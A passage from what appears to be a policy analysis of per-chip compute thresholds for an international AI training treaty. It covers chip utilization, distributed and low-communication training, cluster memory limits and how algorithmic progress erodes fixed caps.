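The published figures don't support a single value of u. Negotiators could instead calculate the utilization each chip would need to reach the cap, then judge whether a skilled team could achieve it. The table gives the required utilization for 10,000 chips running for 180 days under a cap of 10^25 FLOP, assuming 16-bit arithmetic and no losses from linking the chips. The ratings of the L4, L40 and RTX 4070 Ti come from *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026), which collected them from manufacturers' datasheets.

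| Chip | Rated 16-bit speed (trillion FLOP/s) | Utilization needed | Published utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fugaku processor | 12.3 | 523% | unknown |
| P100 | 21 | 306% | |
| RTX 4070 Ti | 80 | 80% | |
| Xeon 8480+ | about 115 | 56% | |
| L4 | 121 | 53% | |
| V100 | 125 | 51% | |
| RTX 4090 | 165 | 39% | 51%, one card |
| L40 | 181 | 36% | |
| MI250X, one of two processors | 191.5 | 34% | 32–38%, speed tests |
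| Ascend 800T A2 | 256 | 25% | |
| A100 | 312 | 21% | 51% |
| H100 | 989 | 7% | 38–43% |
| GB300 | 2,250 | 3% | 13–21% |

The value of u doesn't affect whether chips at either end of the table should be covered. Even Beam's 13% is several times what a GB300 would need to reach the cap, and 10,000 P100s can't reach it in 180 days however good the software is. The value matters for chips between about 80 and 200 trillion FLOP/s. The RTX 4090 should be covered unless linking 10,000 of them wastes more than about a quarter of what one card achieves alone. To reach the cap, the V100 would have to match the best figure for its successor, the A100, which seems possible but difficult.

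The L4 and the V100 have almost the same rated 16-bit speed, but only the L4 has 8-bit floating-point circuits. With the 1.83-fold gain from 8-bit training, the L4 would need to reach only 29% of its rated speed in 16-bit terms, well within what developers achieve on other GPUs. A treaty should therefore cover the L4 before the V100, but any threshold on 16-bit speed that covers the L4 also covers the slightly faster V100. Total processing performance has the same flaw, because the L4 scores about 1,940 and the V100 about 2,000.

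A better rule would rate each chip by its speed in the fastest format it can train in. The L4 would then have a speed of 242 trillion FLOP/s and the V100 would stay at 125 trillion, so a threshold of 161 trillion would separate them. The RTX 4070 Ti, at 160 trillion, would fall just below the threshold. Drafters would have to update the ratings whenever training in a shorter format became practical, and chips with 4-bit circuits would probably be the next to need new ratings.

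CPUs become a hard case if the cap is lower. At 10^24 FLOP, every utilization in the table falls to a tenth of its value, and a Fugaku processor would need 52%. The worked example uses 40%, so it would exempt the processor. The Fugaku-LLM training run would show that 52% is possible only if it took less than four days at 16-bit precision. Negotiators would therefore learn more about whether to cover server processors from a published run time for Fugaku-LLM than from another measurement on H100s.

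## Whether many weak chips can work as one

Ten slow chips can do as many multiplications as one chip that is ten times as fast, but they lose time exchanging results. The formula accounts for this loss with the scaling efficiency, e. The worked example sets e at 1, which assumes that a covert cluster loses no more time than the clusters behind the 40% utilization figure. If e were 0.5, the threshold for a cap of 10^25 FLOP would rise from 161 trillion to 322 trillion FLOP/s, and the treaty would no longer have to cover the A100.

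### Three ways to divide the work

At each training step, the chips process a batch of text, often several million tokens, and calculate the gradient, a small correction to every parameter. The next step starts from the corrected parameters. If each chip trained alone on its own share of the data to the end, the result would be thousands of badly trained models.

Engineers divide the work in three main ways and usually combine them. *Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) calculates how much traffic each causes.

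In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes its own part of the batch. Once per step, the groups sum their gradients so that every copy gets the same update. Each group receives about two numbers per parameter, one as the gradients are summed and one when the totals are sent back. This traffic doesn't grow with the batch, so with a larger batch the chips do more arithmetic for the same amount of communication.

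Tensor parallelism splits each layer of the model across several chips. Each chip multiplies the same tokens by its own slice of the layer and gets a partial sum. The chips must combine these sums before the next layer can start. They exchange results several times per layer, so a model with 100 layers needs hundreds of exchanges for each portion of text. Engineers usually keep tensor parallelism within one server, where the links between chips are fastest.

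Pipeline parallelism gives each chip a block of consecutive layers. When a chip has finished its block, it passes each token's intermediate values to the next chip, and during the backward pass the gradients return the same way. The traffic is light. A model as wide as GPT-3 would send 12,288 numbers per token at each handover. The main cost is idle time, because the last chip can't start until the first portion of text reaches it. With s stages and a batch cut into m portions, the idle share in a simple schedule is

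(s − 1) / (s − 1 + m)

Ten stages that handle the whole batch as one portion are idle 90% of the time. Splitting the batch into 91 portions reduces that to 9%, and newer schedules can remove almost all of the idle time.

### What a small memory costs

A model that fits on a few large chips may need dozens of small ones. Under the Chinchilla recipe of about 20 training tokens per parameter, a run takes 6 × P × 20P operations, or 120 × P². For 10^24 FLOP,

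P = √(10^24 / 120) ≈ 91 billion

During training, each parameter commonly takes 16 bytes: two for the parameter, two for its gradient, and twelve for a more precise copy of the parameter and two running averages that determine the size of the next correction. The total is about 1.5 terabytes, not counting intermediate results. That would fill 19 H100s with 80 gigabytes each, or about 91 chips with 16 gigabytes each, such as the P100.

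Training on the smaller chips therefore means splitting the model into about five times as many pieces, which increases traffic between chips. But 10,000 of them together have 160 terabytes of memory, enough for more than 100 copies of the model, and the traffic can still be modest. A 16-gigabyte chip holds a billion parameters, so data parallelism requires it to receive about 4 gigabytes per step. With batches of 4 million tokens, a 180-day run to 10^24 FLOP takes one step every 34 seconds, so each chip needs roughly 1 gigabit per second, the speed of an ordinary office network. Tensor and pipeline parallelism add to this traffic. A small memory makes a chip harder to use but doesn't by itself rule it out.

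### How far data movement lets a run grow

Erdil and Schneider-Joseph simulated three-month training runs of increasing size, on servers with eight chips each, to find the size at which utilization drops below 80% of what a single chip can sustain. For dense models, that size was about 3 × 10^27 FLOP for the V100, 3 × 10^28 for the A100 and 2 × 10^28 for the H100. Even the V100's limit is 300 times the cap in the worked example.

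These limits exist because engineers can't cut a training run into arbitrarily small pieces. A chip with too small a piece finishes its arithmetic before the next numbers arrive, so the bandwidth of its links and memory limits how small the pieces can be. Engineers could make the pieces larger by enlarging the batch, but beyond a certain batch size, more text per step barely improves the gradient, and most of the extra arithmetic is wasted.

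Latency, the delay before any data arrives, sets a harder limit. Layers and steps must run in order, so their delays add up, and extra chips can't shorten them. With a delay of 9 microseconds per multiplication, no three-month run could much exceed 2 × 10^31 FLOP. The limit varies with the inverse square of the delay. If every layer had to wait about 10 milliseconds for a signal from another city, the limit would be near 2 × 10^25 FLOP, although slow links would probably make such a run impractical first.

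In simplified form, the largest run that stays efficient is proportional to

[(B / L) × r × T / (w² × n)]²

Here B is the batch size, L the number of layers, r the chip's speed and T the run duration. In the smallest piece of work that keeps a chip busy, w is the width of the chip's slice of a layer and n is the number of tokens it processes at once. A chip needs a larger w if it is fast compared with its network connection, and a larger n if it is fast compared with its memory.

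The formula explains why slower chips reach the limit at smaller runs. Suppose a chip has a tenth of the V100's speed, network bandwidth and memory bandwidth. Its speed would be 12.5 trillion FLOP/s, close to that of an ordinary server processor. The ratios of speed to bandwidth stay the same, so a given model can still use only as many chips as before, and those chips do a tenth of the work in the same time. The largest model they can finish training is therefore a tenth as big and needs a tenth of the data, so the run takes a hundredth of the compute. The limit for this chip is about 3 × 10^25 FLOP in three months, or four times that in six, which is still above a cap of 10^25.

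A chip that is fast but poorly connected does worse. Because w is raised to the fourth power, halving only the network bandwidth of a V100 server cuts the limit sixteenfold, to about 2 × 10^26. The H100 comes out slightly behind the older A100 because H100 servers are about three times as fast but have only twice the network bandwidth.

All these figures are theoretical, and squaring magnifies any error. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph warn that such estimates could be wrong by a factor of ten or a hundred. Their model ignores chip failures, which makes it optimistic, but a more generous assumption about batch sizes raises the H100's limit to 3 × 10^33.

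### What imperfect scaling does to the threshold

Suppose the scaling efficiency falls as the cluster grows, in proportion to N^(−b). The useful speed of the cluster then grows only as N × N^(−b), or N^(1−b), so

r = C / (T × u × N^(1−b))

and the threshold falls as N^(−(1−b)). With b = 0.2, ten times as many chips lower it by a factor of 10^0.8, or 6.3, where perfect scaling would lower it tenfold.

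The table applies this to the worked example, with a cap of 10^25 FLOP. It assumes the 40% utilization is correct for 10,000 chips and shows what happens if the violator has 100,000. The values of b for bandwidth and latency are those that Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expect when engineers add chips to a run of fixed size.

| b | What limits the cluster | Fall in the threshold | Threshold with 100,000 chips (trillion FLOP/s) |
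|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | only the speed of the chips | 10-fold | 16 |
| 0.2 | illustration | 6.3-fold | 25 |
| 0.25 | bandwidth, with the work divided in four ways | 5.6-fold | 29 |
| 0.33 | bandwidth, with the work divided in three ways | 4.6-fold | 35 |
| 1 | latency | none | 161 |

The P100, at 21 trillion FLOP/s, is covered in the top row and exempt in all the others. However, negotiators can't treat b as a constant, because it stays near zero until the run approaches its limit and then rises. A run to 10^25 FLOP on well-connected V100s is so far below the limit that b should be close to zero. This supports the worked example's choice of e = 1 for a single site with a good network. Larger values of e make sense only if the chips have poor links or the violator has to spread them across several sites.

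### Training with little communication

Researchers at Google DeepMind published a method in 2023, DiLoCo (distributed low-communication training), that makes poor links much less of an obstacle. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a number of steps without contacting the others. The sites then average the changes to their copies and apply the average with some momentum from earlier rounds. Doing this every 30 steps means sending about a thirtieth of the data they would send if they synchronized at every step.

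The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges. Charles, Teston and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly*, using models with 35 million to 10 billion parameters. The table compares DiLoCo's loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen, with that of ordinary data parallelism on the same amount of training data. A negative number means DiLoCo did better.

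| Parameters | 2 copies | 4 copies | 8 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 million | +0.7% | +2.0% | +3.9% |
| 550 million | +0.2% | +0.7% | +1.7% |
| 2.4 billion | −0.1% | +0.3% | +1.1% |
| 10 billion | −0.2% | +0.3% | not tested |

These percentages understate the wasted compute, because loss falls very slowly as developers add more compute. At the rates in the study, making up for a 1% higher loss takes about 22% more compute. The eight copies at 2.4 billion parameters therefore wasted about a fifth of their compute.

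Charles and colleagues fitted a formula to results from their smaller models in which loss is proportional to P^(−0.0985) × M^0.0116, where M is the number of copies. To keep the loss constant as M grows, P has to grow as M^0.118. Compute grows as the square of P, or M^0.24, so b is about 0.24 when N counts copies instead of chips. At 10 billion parameters, four copies had a loss only about 0.5% higher than a single copy trained with the same momentum, which corresponds to a lower b of about 0.07. The penalty seems to shrink as models grow, but the study didn't go beyond 10 billion parameters or eight copies, so anything larger is extrapolation.

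Charles and colleagues also simulated the bandwidth that much larger models would need. For a Llama 3 model with 405 billion parameters, ordinary data parallelism needs links of about 324 gigabits per second to keep the chips computing 95% of the time. Exchanging data every 100 steps reduces this to 34 gigabits per second, and every 300 steps to 13. A violator willing to leave the chips idle half the time would need 2 gigabits per second if they exchanged data every 100 steps. DiLoCo also works well with larger batches, which eases another limit on conventional training.

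*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest completed training run over ordinary internet links that its developers knew of. Volunteers with at least eight B200s each together trained a model with 72 billion parameters on 1.1 trillion tokens. This took about 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly half the limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues. At most 20 participants contributed at a time, and they came and went freely. Every 30 steps, each participant sent only the largest 64 of every 4,096 changes to the model, rounded to two bits, and saved the rest for later rounds. This compressed the data more than 146-fold. With downloads limited to 500 megabits per second and uploads to 110, each round took 20 minutes of computing and 70 seconds of communication, so the chips were computing 94.5% of the time.

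The utilization, u, is different from that percentage. Eight B200s that process 30 of the run's batches in 20 minutes use about 24% of their rated 16-bit speed. This is close to the 21% that Reflection reached with Beam in a conventional data center, so the slow links seem to have reduced utilization very little.

The finished model scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 65.6% for Meta's Llama 2 70B, which was trained on nearly twice as much text. It did worse on some other tests. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uncontrolled because the models' data and methods differ. They also report that Psyche Consilience, an earlier model trained over the internet, scored only 24.2% on the same exam, about what random guessing would achieve, despite having 40 billion parameters and training on 1.2 trillion tokens.

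More chips also mean more failures. If each chip fails once a year, a cluster of 10,000 has a failure every 53 minutes and a cluster of 100,000 has one every five minutes. In conventional training, one failure can stop everything. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026), from Google, describes a version in which the copies never wait for each other and a central program combines whatever updates have arrived. In simulations, dividing the work among 16 independent groups raised the share of useful time from 40% to 86% with 2.4 million chips, and from 88% to 99% with 150,000. Google ran the actual training on thousands of chips. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a 12-billion-parameter model trained this way across four American regions, on links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second, matched ordinary training on standard tests.

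### Several sites instead of one

Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) contrasts volunteers who pool their machines with large companies that might split a 10-gigawatt training run into ten blocks because no single place can supply the power. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?*, describes such a run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometers apart, but predicts that developers will build multi-gigawatt data centers first. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) notes that large single sites have been convenient for regulators because they are easy to detect and few organizations own them.

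A state that cheats on a treaty would own all its chips, as the companies do, but keep them at small sites, as the volunteers do. This would affect the threshold mainly by raising N, which counts the chips at every site. If a violator could hide ten sites of 10,000 chips each, and the sites could work together without losing efficiency, the threshold for a cap of 10^25 FLOP would fall from 161 trillion to 16 trillion FLOP/s. Applying the two values of b from the DiLoCo experiments to ten copies gives an efficiency of 58% or 85%, and a threshold of 28 trillion or 19 trillion FLOP/s. In either case, the low-communication penalty is small compared with the tenfold increase in chips, though ten sites are more likely to be discovered than one.

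The efficiency figure can cover only the time that chips spend waiting, or it can also cover the learning lost when copies of the model drift apart. Only waiting delays a run from reaching the cap, because the cap counts operations regardless of how much the copies learn from each one. Drift leaves the violator with a weaker model, much as recomputed operations add to the count without improving the result. Negotiators who want to stop anyone from reaching the cap should count only waiting. If they care about the quality of the model, they can also include drift, which permits a somewhat higher threshold.

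### Gaming cards and data-center links

In 2023, Shavit proposed inspecting "ML chips", defined as specialized accelerators with high bandwidth between chips, and used that bandwidth to distinguish them from consumer cards such as the RTX 4090. Shavit thought the largest training runs needed the specialized chips to avoid a large loss of efficiency. The distinction was also convenient for policy, because inspectors could leave people's personal computers alone.

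The distinction has become weaker between sites but may still hold within them. Covenant's participants had slow connections to each other, but inside each server eight B200s shared the model over some of the fastest links available. Each server, at about 18 H100-equivalents, would count as a covered chip cluster under the draft by Scher and colleagues. The run therefore shows that strong machines can cooperate over slow connections, but it does not show that weak chips can.

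INTELLECT-1, an earlier run that Lidin and colleagues use for comparison, is somewhat closer to the case that worries negotiators. Each participant had eight H100s, which together run at half the draft's speed limit. Up to 14 participants trained a 10-billion-parameter model on a trillion tokens, and they spent 82% of the time computing. But the run took only 6 × 10^22 FLOP, and an H100 is not a weak chip. The developers of Puro-2B used only gaming cards, but their model was small enough to need little splitting. Training a large model on thousands of gaming cards would require both frequent exchanges within each group and occasional ones between groups, and none of these projects tested that combination.

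### The draft's limit on memory

The draft by Scher and colleagues already uses memory as well as speed to determine which clusters to cover. A linked set of chips counts if its accelerator memory exceeds 1,280 gigabytes, the combined memory of 16 H100s, even if it is slower than 16 H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues explain that the memory criterion is meant to prevent illicit distributed training, though they still consider speed more important.

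Limiting memory makes sense because, in the basic form of DiLoCo, every site has to hold the entire model. At 16 bytes per parameter, 1,280 gigabytes can hold 80 billion parameters. Training a model that size with the Chinchilla recipe would use 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP, just below the draft's ban at 10^24. The 405-billion-parameter model in the bandwidth simulations would need about 6.5 terabytes at every site, so each site would be covered.

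The next table shows how many chips of each type it takes to exceed the two limits. It uses the 32-gigabyte V100 and the 80-gigabyte A100, though both chips were also sold with less memory.

| Chip | Memory (gigabytes) | Chips needed to exceed the speed limit | Chips needed to exceed the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 16 | 754 | 81 |
| V100 | 32 | 127 | 41 |
| RTX 4090 | 24 | 96 | 54 |
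| A100 | 80 | 51 | 17 |
| H100 | 80 | 17 | 17 |
| B200 | 180 | 8 | 8 |

The memory limit makes no difference for the newest chips, but it reduces the permitted number of P100s by a factor of nine. Older chips have a lot of memory for their speed, and they are the chips a per-chip threshold is most likely to miss. One drawback of the limit is that a gaming café with 54 RTX 4090s in one building would have to register as a covered chip cluster.

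This limit isn't a firm barrier, however. A developer can train a smaller model on more text, and an 80-billion-parameter model would reach 10^24 FLOP at 26 tokens per parameter, well within normal practice. The limit also counts only accelerator memory, and Covenant's participants moved data out of that memory whenever the chips weren't using the data. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, concludes from simulations that linked clusters below the proposed size limit could pass the cap at extra cost, and recommends limits on memory as well as speed.

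The draft's test for links helps less. Scher and colleagues set it at 25 gigabits per second because home and office internet connections are slower, but Covenant's links ran at one-fiftieth of that speed. The clause about machines that work jointly on a task would still cover a run like Covenant's, but inspectors can enforce it only if they know what the machines are doing.

Another article would let the treaty's technical body restrict the bandwidth between chips at declared sites, so that the chips could run finished models but not train new ones. Running a model requires far less traffic between chips than conventional training does. Low-communication training methods narrow that difference, so a restriction designed for conventional training may be too loose to prevent their use.

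### Adding memory or bandwidth to a per-chip test

A rule for individual chips could use these measures to cover more chips or fewer. It could add chips below the speed threshold if they have a large memory. Or it could cover chips above the threshold only if they also have a large memory or fast links. The second option is tempting because it would exempt gaming cards and server processors, the two groups that make a low threshold so unpopular.

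Memory size is a poor basis for such an exemption. Some phones have as much memory as a P100, and many servers can hold over a terabyte in ordinary memory modules. An annex would have to specify whether a server processor's modules count as accelerator memory, because if they do, a single server might exceed the draft's cluster limit. The more basic problem is that a violator can make up for small memory by using more chips.

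Memory bandwidth separates the products better. It is about 900 gigabytes per second for the V100, 1,000 for the RTX 4090 and 307 for the Xeon 8480+. For training, though, bandwidth matters relative to the chip's speed. The Xeon can perform about 375 operations in the time it takes to read one byte, and the H100 about 295 at 16-bit precision. The Xeon therefore needs pieces of work only about a quarter larger than the H100 does to stay busy, which is too small a difference to justify exempting it.

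Link speed has the strongest technical case, since the limit on efficient training depends so heavily on it. But a manufacturer can evade a legal test based on link speed by slowing a chip's links without reducing its arithmetic speed, as early US export rules that used such a test showed. Low-communication training also weakens the test, because it lets a violator use slow links between sites.

It would be safer to cover chips based on their speed, keep the memory limit in the rule for clusters, and use link speed only to estimate e for each type of chip. The treaty could then exempt owners of the RTX 4090 if a large cluster wasted more than about a quarter of its cards' output. A training test on a few hundred linked cards, with a model too large for any one of them, would give negotiators much better evidence than the absence of a fast connector on the card.

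## How algorithmic progress moves the threshold

Developers keep finding better training methods and better data, so training a model of a given ability takes fewer FLOP each year. The thresholds so far don't account for this algorithmic progress, because they were calculated as if 10^25 FLOP produced the same capability in any year. Such progress weakens any fixed cap, and it may also change the per-chip threshold, depending on how negotiators respond.

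### Capability, caps and chips

The formula r = C / (N × T × u × e) has no term for the quality of the training method. If negotiators leave the cap at 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the worked example stays at 161 trillion FLOP/s however much algorithms improve, but the models developers can train under the cap become more capable. Let g be the factor by which the compute needed for a given capability falls each year. After t years, a run at the cap achieves what would take 10^25 × g^t FLOP today. If g is 3, then two years from now a developer who obeys the cap can train a model that would take 9 × 10^25 FLOP today.

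Negotiators who want to hold capability constant have to lower the cap by the same factor every year. The threshold is proportional to the cap, so it falls just as fast.

Better distributed training lowers the threshold even if the cap never changes. Low-communication methods let a violator combine chips at several sites, which raises N while reducing e only slightly. Software that makes better use of each chip also lowers the threshold, by raising u. In their suggestions for future work, Koopmanschap and Barten write that better algorithms mean the cap has to come down, while faster hardware and low-bandwidth training make an existing cap harder to enforce.

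Some innovations change both the number of operations training needs and the share of the chips' rated speed it uses, sometimes improving one while worsening the other. A sparse model such as Beam needs far fewer operations per token than a dense model of the same size, which counts as algorithmic progress. But Beam also used a smaller share of its chips' rated speed than the dense models did. A violator who switches to a sparse model may therefore cut training time by a smaller proportion than FLOP, and estimates of progress measured in FLOP leave this loss out.

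### How quickly the threshold falls

If the cap falls by a factor of g each year and the other inputs stay the same, the threshold after t years is

r(t) = r(0) × g^(−t)

and it falls tenfold in ln 10 / ln g years. That is 5.7 years if g is 1.5, 2.1 years if g is 3 and 1.3 years if g is 6. The table starts from the worked example with a cap of 10^25 FLOP and gives thresholds in trillions of FLOP/s.

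| Years from now | g = 1.5 | g = 3 | g = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 161 | 161 | 161 |
| 1 | 107 | 54 | 27 |
| 2 | 71 | 18 | 4.5 |
| 3 | 48 | 6.0 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 21 | 0.7 | 0.02 |

In the middle column, the treaty would have to cover the V100 within three months and the P100 within two years. In the last column, it would have to cover a phone processor that performs 2 trillion FLOP/s in about two and a half years.

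Ordinary chips also get faster, so they rise to meet the falling threshold. If the speed of some type of chip grows by a factor of h each year, it reaches the threshold when r_chip × h^t equals r(0) × g^(−t), which gives

t = ln(r(0) / r_chip) / (ln g + ln h)

NVIDIA's top gaming card performed about 71 trillion FLOP/s in 2020, 165 trillion in 2022 and about 210 trillion in 2025, when adding up results at 32 bits. This is growth of roughly 1.3-fold a year. A cap of 10^25 FLOP would already cover the newest of these, the RTX 5090, so the more interesting case is a cap of 10^26, where the threshold starts at 1,608 trillion FLOP/s. If g is 3,

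t = ln(1,608 / 210) / (ln 3 + ln 1.3) ≈ 1.5 years

| g | Years until the treaty covers the RTX 5090 | Years until it covers the top gaming card then on sale |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 5.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 1.9 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 1.1 | 1.0 |

Faster gaming cards cut two years from the time before the cap affects gamers if algorithms improve slowly, but make little difference if algorithms improve sixfold a year. In every row, a cap that seems high enough not to affect gamers will affect them within a few years.

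Limits on clusters decay in the same way. Scher and colleagues point out that if algorithms improve threefold a year, the size of cluster that needs monitoring shrinks to a third each year. At that rate, their limit of 16 H100-equivalents would fall below the speed of a single RTX 4090 in a little over four years. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers and think it would be wrong to try. This is their main argument for restricting research as well as hardware.

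### Estimates of the growth rate

Scher and colleagues take their threefold figure from *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024). That paper fitted a statistical model to more than 200 language-model results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the compute needed to predict text with a given accuracy halved about every eight months. Its range for the halving time, 5 to 14 months, corresponds to progress of between 1.8-fold and 5.3-fold a year. This historical average predates reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and MIRI expects newer data to show a much faster trend.

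An average also hides sudden jumps in progress. In the 2024 estimate, according to Scher and colleagues, a 7.2-fold saving came from one invention, the transformer design that nearly all language models now use. A second invention of that size would cut the threshold in the worked example from 161 trillion to 22 trillion FLOP/s as soon as a violator learned of it.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, measured progress by test results instead of text prediction. They placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, on the assumption that a model's score follows an S-shaped curve as its capability overtakes the difficulty of the test. They then related capability to training compute:

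capability = k × ln(FLOP) + b

Here k is the return on extra compute, and b reflects the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they used three generations of Meta's Llama models, each with four sizes trained by the same recipe, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models of each period, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a fixed capability therefore fell each year by a factor of

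exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

The estimate of algorithmic progress is very uncertain because k is in the exponent. The central estimate is a factor of 4, 5 or 20 a year, depending on which Llama generation supplies k, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. A factor of 1 would leave the threshold unchanged, while a factor of 50 would lower it tenfold in seven months. Ho and colleagues also tracked the models with the best algorithms for their size, instead of the most capable ones, and found progress of about ninefold a year.

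If a cap held training compute fixed, capability would still rise by about 0.3 units a year on their scale, roughly half the distance from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. By their conversion, the length of task a model can complete, measured by how long a person would need, would about triple every year.

In more recent evidence from a developer, Kaplan (2026) writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Kaplan adds that outside estimates of training compute have usually been too high. A cap of 10^26 FLOP would not have stopped Anthropic from training those models. The per-chip threshold for that cap exempts even the H100, so someone with a covert cluster of 10,000 H100s might have been able to train some of them too.

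Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) describes a model that matches DeepSeek V4 Pro Base, a leading open model before post-training, with about one-fiftieth of the FLOP. Magic, an AI company, puts the run at around half of GPT-3's pretraining compute, or about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP. This is less than a sixth of the level at which the draft by Scher and colleagues bans training. On their assumptions, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored could repeat the run in 115 days. No outsider setting a cap in 2025 could have allowed for Magic's method. Even if algorithmic efficiency improved sixfold a year, a 50-fold gain would take more than two years.

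Figures from OpenAI suggest that pretraining loss has recently begun to fall faster. In November 2026 the company published the pretraining loss, or log-perplexity, of 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, analyzes these figures. It finds that the loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast.

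The figures track loss by release date, so the sevenfold speedup combines better algorithms with larger training runs and doesn't mean that g has risen sevenfold. A forum comment, gw's Shortform (2026), suggests that the speedup came from OpenAI applying two years of research and a stock of unused compute at once, after failing to scale up pretraining for two years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, likewise observes that the company's pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Mowshowitz also reports a suspicion that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact, and OpenAI acknowledges that its test sample is small.

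If progress was merely delayed, its average pace is less alarming. Log-perplexity fell by an average of about 0.05 a year over the four years from late 2022, roughly twice the earlier rate. That lower average would not help a treaty's inspectors much, because they would still have faced most of the four years' improvement within nine months.

### Whether small runs gain as much as large ones

Ho and colleagues assume that better algorithms save the same proportion of compute at every scale, but lacked the data to test this. The assumption matters for weak chips, which can complete only fairly small runs. If most of the savings appear only in very large runs, a violator with old hardware benefits much less than the headline rates imply.

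*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) argues that the efficiency gained from better algorithms does depend on the scale of compute. The 2024 estimate implies that algorithms became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. When the researchers tested the main innovations in small models, they could explain less than a tenfold gain, and less than a hundredfold after adding others from the literature. Most of the missing gain came from replacing LSTMs, an older design, with transformers, because the transformer's advantage grows with the amount of compute.

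Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, ran a similar test on the period since then. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained small models on combinations of the two, and compared the results on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At 10^19 FLOP, newer data made training 12 times as efficient and newer recipes 3.7 times. The gains were mostly independent, so multiplying them is reasonable:

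(12 × 3.7)^(1/6) ≈ 1.9

or 1.9-fold a year, at which the threshold would take 3.6 years to fall tenfold.

Patel and Han caution that this doesn't prove model research achieved little. Much of that research made larger runs possible by solving problems that small runs don't have, such as unstable training and memory shortages. By contrast, they expect the benefit of better data to shrink with scale. A small model has little capacity and is harmed by poor text, whereas a large one can learn from almost any text and would have too little of it after strict filtering.

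If savings grow with scale, the exponential formula overstates how much a treaty with a low cap must reduce its threshold. Suppose an innovation cuts the compute needed for a 10^26 FLOP run by a factor of 10, but for a 10^24 FLOP run by only a factor of 3. To hold capability constant, a treaty with the higher cap would have to reduce its threshold from 1,608 trillion to 161 trillion FLOP/s, and one with the lower cap from 16 trillion to about 5 trillion. Each reduction also moves the cap to a scale where the next innovation of this kind saves less, so the decline would slow.

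If algorithmic savings are the same at every scale, weak chips get the full benefit and the formula holds. Better data could help weak chips even more. A violator with slow chips might gain most from a well-filtered public dataset, which governments could not recall, just as they could not recall the parameters of an open model.

Patel and Han's largest runs were 100,000 times smaller than a cap of 10^24, while most models in the benchmark study were far larger than those runs. Magic's run falls in the wide gap between them, at the scale that matters for a covert cluster, and it shows a large saving over a contemporary recipe. I would not base a treaty on the assumption that algorithms developed for large runs don't help smaller ones.

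### Gains outside pretraining

Pretraining is only part of how models improve. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capability index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as before, around the time developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. In a related analysis, Epoch AI notes that developers also began spending more computation on running models in the same months, so it is hard to tell which change contributed most. One of its four measures showed no acceleration. That test gives a model five attempts to write working code without tools, a setting that recent reinforcement learning has not focused on.

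*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. The two models are 0.74 units apart on the separate scale that Ho and colleagues use. At their average k, a developer would need about 80 times as much pretraining compute to close that gap.

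The draft by Scher and colleagues counts reinforcement learning as training, so its operations count toward a cap. But each of these operations can add much more capability than one used for pretraining. Reinforcement learning also suits scattered hardware, since chips can generate attempts at a task with little communication. And Articles II and IV, which define and limit training runs, don't specify whether the compute from successive post-training runs on the same model is added together. If it isn't, a developer could do repeated runs, each below 10^23 FLOP.

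Distillation, in which developers train a small model on the outputs of a stronger one, has a similar effect. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their estimate because the final training run leaves out some of the computation used to produce them. A treaty cap wouldn't count that computation either, because the draft defines a training run as a process that optimizes a model's parameters, and generating text with the stronger model doesn't change any parameters. People may keep using models from before the agreement, so a violator would have many models to distill from.

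A violator can save even more compute by starting from an existing open model. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. If a violator wants a model that would take 10^25 FLOP from scratch, and an open model supplies nine-tenths of that work, only 10^24 FLOP remain. The threshold that would stop the violator then falls from 161 trillion to 16 trillion FLOP/s. The draft's lower limit on post-training prevents this only on chips that inspectors can see.

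A training cap doesn't restrict the computation used to run a model. A model with Beam's 23.4 billion active parameters needs about 47 billion operations to produce a token. Ten thousand chips just below the threshold of 161 trillion FLOP/s, working at 10% of their rated speed, could produce more than 3 million tokens a second. Scher and colleagues consider controls on using models more invasive than controls on training them, and think it is much easier to check that nobody is creating a new model than to check what an existing one is doing. They therefore want an agreement in place before models become dangerous to run.

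### How the draft agreement responds

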